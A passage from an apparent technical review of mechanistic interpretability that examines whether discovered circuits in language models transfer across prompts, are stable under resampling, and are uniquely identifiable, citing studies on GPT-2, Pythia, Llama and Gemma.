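Researchers don't normally mix addition prompts with entity binding prompts, but even the prompts for a single task might involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names. For example, one variant of the indirect object task has three people instead of two, and another uses "Person X" instead of "Mary". They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in up to three models. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

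| Task | Pairs tested | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. This total mostly reflects entity binding, which supplied about three quarters of the pairs. Sequence completion pairs always transferred. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for retrieving the first of eight items scored 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth. Other failures may have been slight, because the test counts any shortfall larger than the noise as a failure.

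The 86 one-way transfers are hard to interpret. If a circuit for sums of three numbers also works on sums of two, the model may use the same mechanism for both plus something extra for the third number, or it may have two mechanisms that partly overlap. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Their circuits also shared the fewest edges, but the difference was small, with a median Jaccard similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

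### Sorting prompts before the search

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose is to group the prompts first and then look for a circuit in each group. ADAG clusters neurons that behave alike across prompts, whereas this method clusters prompts that seem to use the same edges:

1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
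3. Use principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which the prompts differ, to compress each prompt's marks into 20 numbers.
4. Group the prompts with k-means.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

In GPT-2 small, the method divided a mixture of indirect object and repeated-sequence prompts into seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. The groups' circuits were faithful on their own task and mostly scored near zero on the other. Circuits from random groups of the same prompts worked on both tasks.

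Separating variants of one task was harder. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit had transferred to the other variant, the method placed 87–100% of prompts in groups dominated by one variant, although the researchers had told it how many groups to form. Different wordings could produce different attribution scores even if the mechanism were the same, so the faithfulness of the resulting circuits is a better test. In four of the seven cases, different circuits were clearly faithful to different variants, and a fifth case showed a weaker version of this pattern. Circuits built from random groups of prompts showed the pattern in two cases.

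For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ. These hypotheses are most useful when the differences are large, which limits what researchers can currently learn from the method about a new task.

### Circuits for a single prompt

A more radical response is to look for a circuit that explains a single answer rather than a task. Wu and Barez (2026) found in *Query Circuits* that ordinary search methods do this poorly. With 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small, a circuit found using a single indirect object sentence recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on that sentence. A circuit found using scores averaged over the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset. Gradients for a single prompt are noisy, and averaging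 over many prompts reduces the noise.

Wu and Barez therefore find ten circuits for each prompt, one from the prompt itself and nine from paraphrases, and keep whichever best reproduces the model's output on the original. They tested this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges averaged a score of 0.6, where 1 means the circuit matches the model exactly. A circuit found from the original prompt alone needed about half of the edges to score as well.

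The score of 0.6 is probably somewhat inflated, because Wu and Barez selected each circuit for its score on the same prompt. But they have evidence that the selection isn't only luck. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, they removed the gender-related features they found in the most faithful of the ten circuits. This reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the least faithful circuit.

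The success of the paraphrases also suggests that differences between two prompts' circuits can come from the search rather than the model. For the indirect object task, the "paraphrases" were other sentences from the dataset, and a circuit found on one of them sometimes explained the original sentence better than the circuit found on the original itself. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing examples with equivalent ones can change a discovered circuit substantially. Low overlap between single-prompt circuits is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms unless the differences follow a pattern.

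In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) did find a pattern. Their method, ACC++, explains why each attention head attends where it does, which RelP leaves out. It splits the head's input into small signals, each consisting of what one earlier part of the model writes along one direction that the head can read. It removes the signals that contribute most to the head's attention, one at a time, until the attention falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that wrote those signals. ACC++ needs only one ordinary run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

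In GPT-2 small, the circuits for indirect object sentences formed two clear clusters, depending on whether "Mary" or "John" came first. In Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size, they formed smaller clusters by wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then".

The name mover at layer 9, head 9 appeared in both of GPT-2's clusters but received different signals in each. In the sentence "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover uses this to find the name. When the correct name comes first, this cue would point to the wrong name, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A circuit made of components would include the same head in both cases and wouldn't show the difference. Finding the same components across prompts therefore doesn't show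 that a model does the same thing on every prompt.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the clusters, because a language model wrote them. In a statistical test, the descriptions did better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal.

### Consistency and generalisation

Sun argues that consistency can help predict where a model will fail. To measure what Sun calls *circuit stability*, a researcher divides a task into subtasks, measures how similarly the model's soft circuits rank the edges for randomly chosen pairs of subtasks, and averages the results. If the task can be divided in several ways, the researcher uses the lowest average.

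Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits fell into about five families, including one for sums whose first number was longer and another for sums whose second number was longer. A model that had fully learned that a + b equals b + a would not need both. In some cases, moving the longer number from first to second also changed Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by more than 20%. The number of families depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as related. Sun required a rank correlation of 0.6, but at 0.4 there would be only one family.

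Using more consistent circuits across versions of a task isn't always better. Adding parentheses to a Boolean expression that contains only "not" and a truth value never changes the answer. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, still used different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added them. Parentheses can change the answer in expressions that also contain "and", so different circuits are appropriate there. The model used different circuits for these expressions too, but its accuracy was more stable.

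These results come from a few tasks and are mostly correlations. Sun also found that asking two models to reason step by step raised their stability and accuracy on questions about sports. But reasoning step by step changes so much else about the models' processing that this result doesn't show that stability caused the improvement in accuracy.

### How general a circuit should be

A circuit for one prompt can be precise, but researchers can't use it to predict how the model will process the next prompt. Circuits for whole tasks cover more cases but may combine several mechanisms or consist largely of parts that every task needs. As a compromise, Franco and colleagues suggest tracing many prompts separately, clustering the circuits and describing each cluster by its most typical member. This seems the best of the three approaches when the clusters are as clear as they were in GPT-2 small.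 When they aren't, researchers can at least test a circuit on prompts that differ in wording and difficulty from those used to find it.

Claims about several models raise a similar problem. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit. It could mean that the circuits' parts perform the same function, develop at the same stage of training, lie at similar depths, connect to other parts in the same way or have similar weights.

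Trott tracked heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine training runs per size. These heads consistently emerged after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their positions varied considerably. A claim about when models learn these heads may therefore generalise even when a claim about a particular layer does not.

### Editing models and removing behaviours

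Many proposals for editing a model assume that a behaviour has its own parts. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey of ways to make models forget, states that the edited parts should cover the target across all relevant queries and spare related content that the model should keep. The first requirement is close to consistency and the second to specificity. In Li and Subramani's experiments, component circuits generally failed on specificity, and neuron circuits did poorly on consistency.

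Removing one task's neuron circuit also harmed other tasks a fair amount. In Gemma-2-2B, when each task's own circuit was removed, addition lost all of its accuracy and the three multiple-choice tasks lost 55–72% of theirs. When another task's circuit was removed instead, these four tasks still lost 26–31% of their accuracy.

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. Disabling whole heads and MLP blocks would probably damage unrelated abilities. Disabling neurons identified from one set of requests would do less damage, but the model might answer a differently worded request with other neurons. The experiments so far cover only models with up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers. Larger models may separate their abilities more cleanly, but the developer would need to show this for the model in question.

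Li and Subramani say that their results apply less directly to safety methods that change activations along a chosen direction instead of disabling whole components. But directions can also overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that changing an activation along one direction also changes its projection onto any overlapping direction. If the cosine between two directions is 0.3, subtracting 1 along the first also subtracts 0.3 along the second. The review recommends checking that an edit does more than removing features indiscriminately would. It also notes that changing activations while the model runs leaves the weights intact, so the edit doesn't protect against someone who has them.

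Developers also need to look for damage where they don't expect it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that compares a model before and after a change to find such damage. Its test cases include a Llama 3 model with ten edited facts and a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

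## Whether other circuits explain the same behaviour

Several circuits can each be faithful and necessary for the same behaviour. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would single out one value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it passes the tests researchers use and no incompatible explanation does. An explanation may not be identifiable because several subgraphs pass the same test, or because one subgraph fits several algorithms. A separate problem is instability, where the search returns a different circuit when researchers change the prompts or settings. More data can reduce instability, but it doesn't help if several explanations would pass the tests regardless of the number of prompts.

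### A tie that more data cannot break

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem using the earlier network, which outputs the larger of two units, a and b. Both units copy an input x. The circuits {a}, {b} and {a, b} all reproduce the output perfectly when everything else is set to zero. Preferring small circuits makes the problem worse because it rules out {a, b}, the only circuit that describes the whole network. It also leaves {a} and {b} tied, and no rule that treats the two units alike can break the tie.

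A further experiment does separate the three circuits. Researchers can set one unit to 1 while the input is 0 and compare the network's output with what each circuit predicts:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 0, a set to 1 | x = 0, b set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {a} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {b} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {a, b} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding experiments can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. The units to set are obvious in this network, but in a large one the redundant paths may change with the prompt, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

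### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

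They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both of its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "on" and AND if the cut-off is 0.7, so both readings fit the activations. The researchers kept every combination of readings that stayed consistent from layer to layer, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

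The researchers also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that might carry it out. Many algorithms compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tested two candidates with interchange interventions. Both passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways. So swaps did not identify a single explanation here, although they do decide between the competing explanations of the network with units a and b.

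Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. The true counts are higher, because the researchers skipped circuits that contained most of the network. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

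The totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations differ, since many of the circuits may be identical except for a connection or two. Some of the ambiguity may also come from the vocabulary. The activation of the neuron in the example above rises steadily with the number of inputs that are on, so "adds its inputs" describes it better than OR or AND. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation.

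It is also unclear how far these findings apply to networks trained on richer data. The closest test in the study used a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Almost separate circuits in GPT-2

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for one that differs from a circuit they already have. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this by learning a mask for every edge of GPT-2 small, much as Edge Pruning does. The training objective rewarded circuits that did the task with every other edge set to zero and whose removal stopped the model from doing it. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

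For the indirect object task, this gave two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96. Each predicted the right name 100% of the time on its own. Removing either one from the model cut accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. On eight other sets of prompts, pairs of circuits had accuracies of 91–100% and shared 5–11% of their combined edges.

Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits operate in the intact model and that neither is a backup for the other. They see a single sparse circuit as one of many equally valid accounts of the behaviour.

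There is strong evidence that each circuit can do the task, but weaker evidence that the model uses both. Removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model failed. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off, which it never is in normal use.

The two circuits share 96 edges, roughly double the 46 or so that two random sets of these sizes would share, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. When they repeated the search 20 times with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, whereas random sets would almost certainly have had none in common. A circuit of only those 11 edges produced the right name over 90% of the time.

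From these 11, the researchers extracted a circuit with just three edges and an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. This is strange because that head works against the right answer in the intact model.

The circuit probably gives the head only the information it copies, not the information that determines where it attends, so the head attends to all the words equally. If the head lowers the score of every name it attends to, it will lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. This would solve the task, but the intact model relies on a different method. A circuit can therefore work in isolation only because cutting it off from the rest of the model changed how its parts behave.

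Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. Without them, no search found a circuit for the whole task with accuracy above 80%, but searches succeeded when all the sentences mentioned the two names in the same order. Such sentences make the task easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can output the first name without noticing which one is repeated.

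Several search methods find more than one circuit for the same behaviour. ACDC's results again depended on the order of its tests, and EAP found different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the sentences. With Edge Pruning, the number of alternatives depended on how much of the model's output the circuit had to reproduce. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their edges when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A stricter test seems to reduce the number of alternatives, but it did not eliminate them.

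Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect other circuits to explain the same behaviour. If four edges add 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the logit difference, then 4 + 1 and 3 + 2 give the same total with no edges in common. The number of ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2 small's edges has more than 1,900 digits, so many choices will give nearly the same total. A small discrepancy doesn't matter as long as the right answer still has the higher logit.

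Their proof assumes that the edges' contributions add up in roughly this way. It shows that circuits with the same output exist, but not that each corresponds to a procedure the model carries out.

### How much the circuit depends on the sample

Even the same algorithm may produce a different circuit each time it is run. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for EAP-IG on three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one experiment they used bootstrapping: they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard similarity of their edges.

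| What changed | Average similarity | Answers that differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

The order of these results is surprising, since two resamples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. The averages also aren't fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the grammar task's prompts.

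One cause of the instability is that an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt, even when measured exactly. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean when the researchers measured effects exactly, and often exceeded the mean when they estimated effects with plain EAP. A ranking based on average scores can therefore easily change with the sample of prompts.

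Changing the method had larger effects. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges. On the indirect object task, the similarity between two circuits was as low as 0.071.

However, these extreme cases provide little evidence about good circuits. The indirect object circuits contained only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they would all have failed an ordinary faithfulness test.

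Changing the attribution method can change the discovered circuit more than changing the task does. Li and Subramani found that the circuits EAP-IG and RelP produced for the same task had an average similarity of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons, while EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

Two circuits can have low similarity and still agree on every edge that clearly matters. Suppose each circuit contains 20 edges. Ten edges always score highly, and 100 others are nearly tied for the remaining ten places. Circuits found from two different samples will usually share the ten strong edges and about one other, for a similarity of 11/29, or 0.38. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a measure that gave more weight to important edges might reveal a stable core. They also say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't demonstrate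 it, because some of the instability may come from small samples and rough estimates.

### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

A method that finds convincing explanations where there is nothing to explain can't be trusted elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they did not correct for the number of regions they tested.

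The equivalent check for a neural network is to randomise its weights and run the whole analysis again. If researchers do this B times, and r of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (r + 1)/(B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper applies this check to probes rather than circuits. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomised copies. A random network still preserves some information about its input words, which may be enough for a crude guess at the sentiment. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers, while probes for the location of places in Pythia-160M clearly did so in the last layers.

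The check also applies to circuits. Conmy and colleagues ran a check of this kind when they tested mask learning on networks with reset weights. It would be useful to know how well Chen and colleagues' search does on an untrained GPT-2.

Passing the test is a fairly weak requirement, as the paper says. A pass shows that a result depends on what the network learned, but not that it is the only possible result. In the network with two redundant units, {a} and {b} would both do better than circuits from most random networks, so the test would not help to choose between them.

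### Matching any network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm by swapping activations. Its predictions are more specific, but researchers must first decide which aspects of the activations correspond to each variable in the algorithm. They do this with an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search uses linear maps that rotate the axes.

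Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to every algorithm that solves it. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.
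- The network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

Under these conditions, the map can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output, and produce activations that make the network give that output. Because the map itself then computes the algorithm, the test doesn't show whether the network does.

The experiments show that training can find such maps, at least for simple tasks. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm for the indirect object task that first determines the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, swaps had the predicted effect nearly 100% of the time, even in models with random weights. The two smallest models never learn the task.

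Two replies have some force. The first is to allow only linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the success of a linear map followed the model's own ability much more closely than the success of a nonlinear map did. The second is to test the map on new material. The nonlinear map failed on test sentences with names that were not in its training data, as one would expect if it had memorised that data.

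Neither reply is complete. Allowing only linear maps means assuming that the network stores its variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that assumption but say they cannot formally justify it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may be doing some of the task themselves.

### What the replies give up

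The sceptical argument has three premises:

1. A causal explanation of a prediction identifies the parts and steps that produced it.
2. Researchers judge such explanations by their faithfulness, their size and the effects of interventions.
3. Incompatible explanations can do equally well by these standards.

If all three are true, a good score doesn't show that a circuit produced the prediction. The problem applies equally to someone who believes that each network carries out one particular algorithm, because they still need evidence of which algorithm it is.

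One defence is that the rival circuits may be compatible. In the network with two redundant units, a and b are each sufficient. Different circuits may also be responsible for different prompts, as Rai and colleagues found for variants of the same task. And Trott points out that the same function can occur in different positions, so two circuits with few edges in common might still do the same thing.

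This defence is convincing where researchers can show that both paths are active in the intact model. Researchers who rely on it can no longer claim to have found *the* circuit, or expect that removing a circuit will remove the behaviour. They would have to report {a, b}, or the whole set of candidates, instead of whichever one the search returned. The defence also doesn't cover cases in which two algorithms assign different roles to the same neurons.

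A more pragmatic defence is that explanations are tools for prediction and control, so they don't have to be unique. In the logic-gate study, Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

The comparison somewhat overstates how far two circuits agree, because the two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, while two circuits may agree only on the prompts and interventions that researchers have tried. The circuits {a} and {b} make different predictions when someone sets a to 1, and a developer who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know which prediction is right. Anyone who accepts this defence also gives up the original question of what caused the network's prediction, and settles for a model that gives the same answers.

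The statistical defence is that instability is a common problem with standard remedies. In their variance analysis, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much circuits vary across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest a minimum average similarity of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. EAP-IG's average under bootstrapping is 0.561, well below this minimum.

Researchers can also use bootstrapping to choose the edges, as in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), the consistent-sign entry in the competition described earlier. Suppose edge A has an average score of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, and edge B has an average of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.5. An ordinary ranking places B above A. But B's average would fall below zero in about 12% of resamples and A's almost never would, so a strict consistent-sign rule would keep only A.

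However, such a rule may discard edges that matter a great deal on a minority of prompts. A rule that keeps only positive edges also leaves out the parts that work against the right answer. The entry therefore used bootstrapping when the goal was the highest possible performance, but fixed the share of positive edges when the goal was to match the model. In all six comparisons, fixing this share as well as bootstrapping brought the circuits closer to the model's behaviour than bootstrapping alone, or left them equally close.

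These scores measure faithfulness, so they don't show whether circuits chosen by bootstrapping vary less from one sample to the next. Resampling also can't help when the tests can't distinguish between two circuits, since {a} and {b} would remain equally faithful on any number of prompts.
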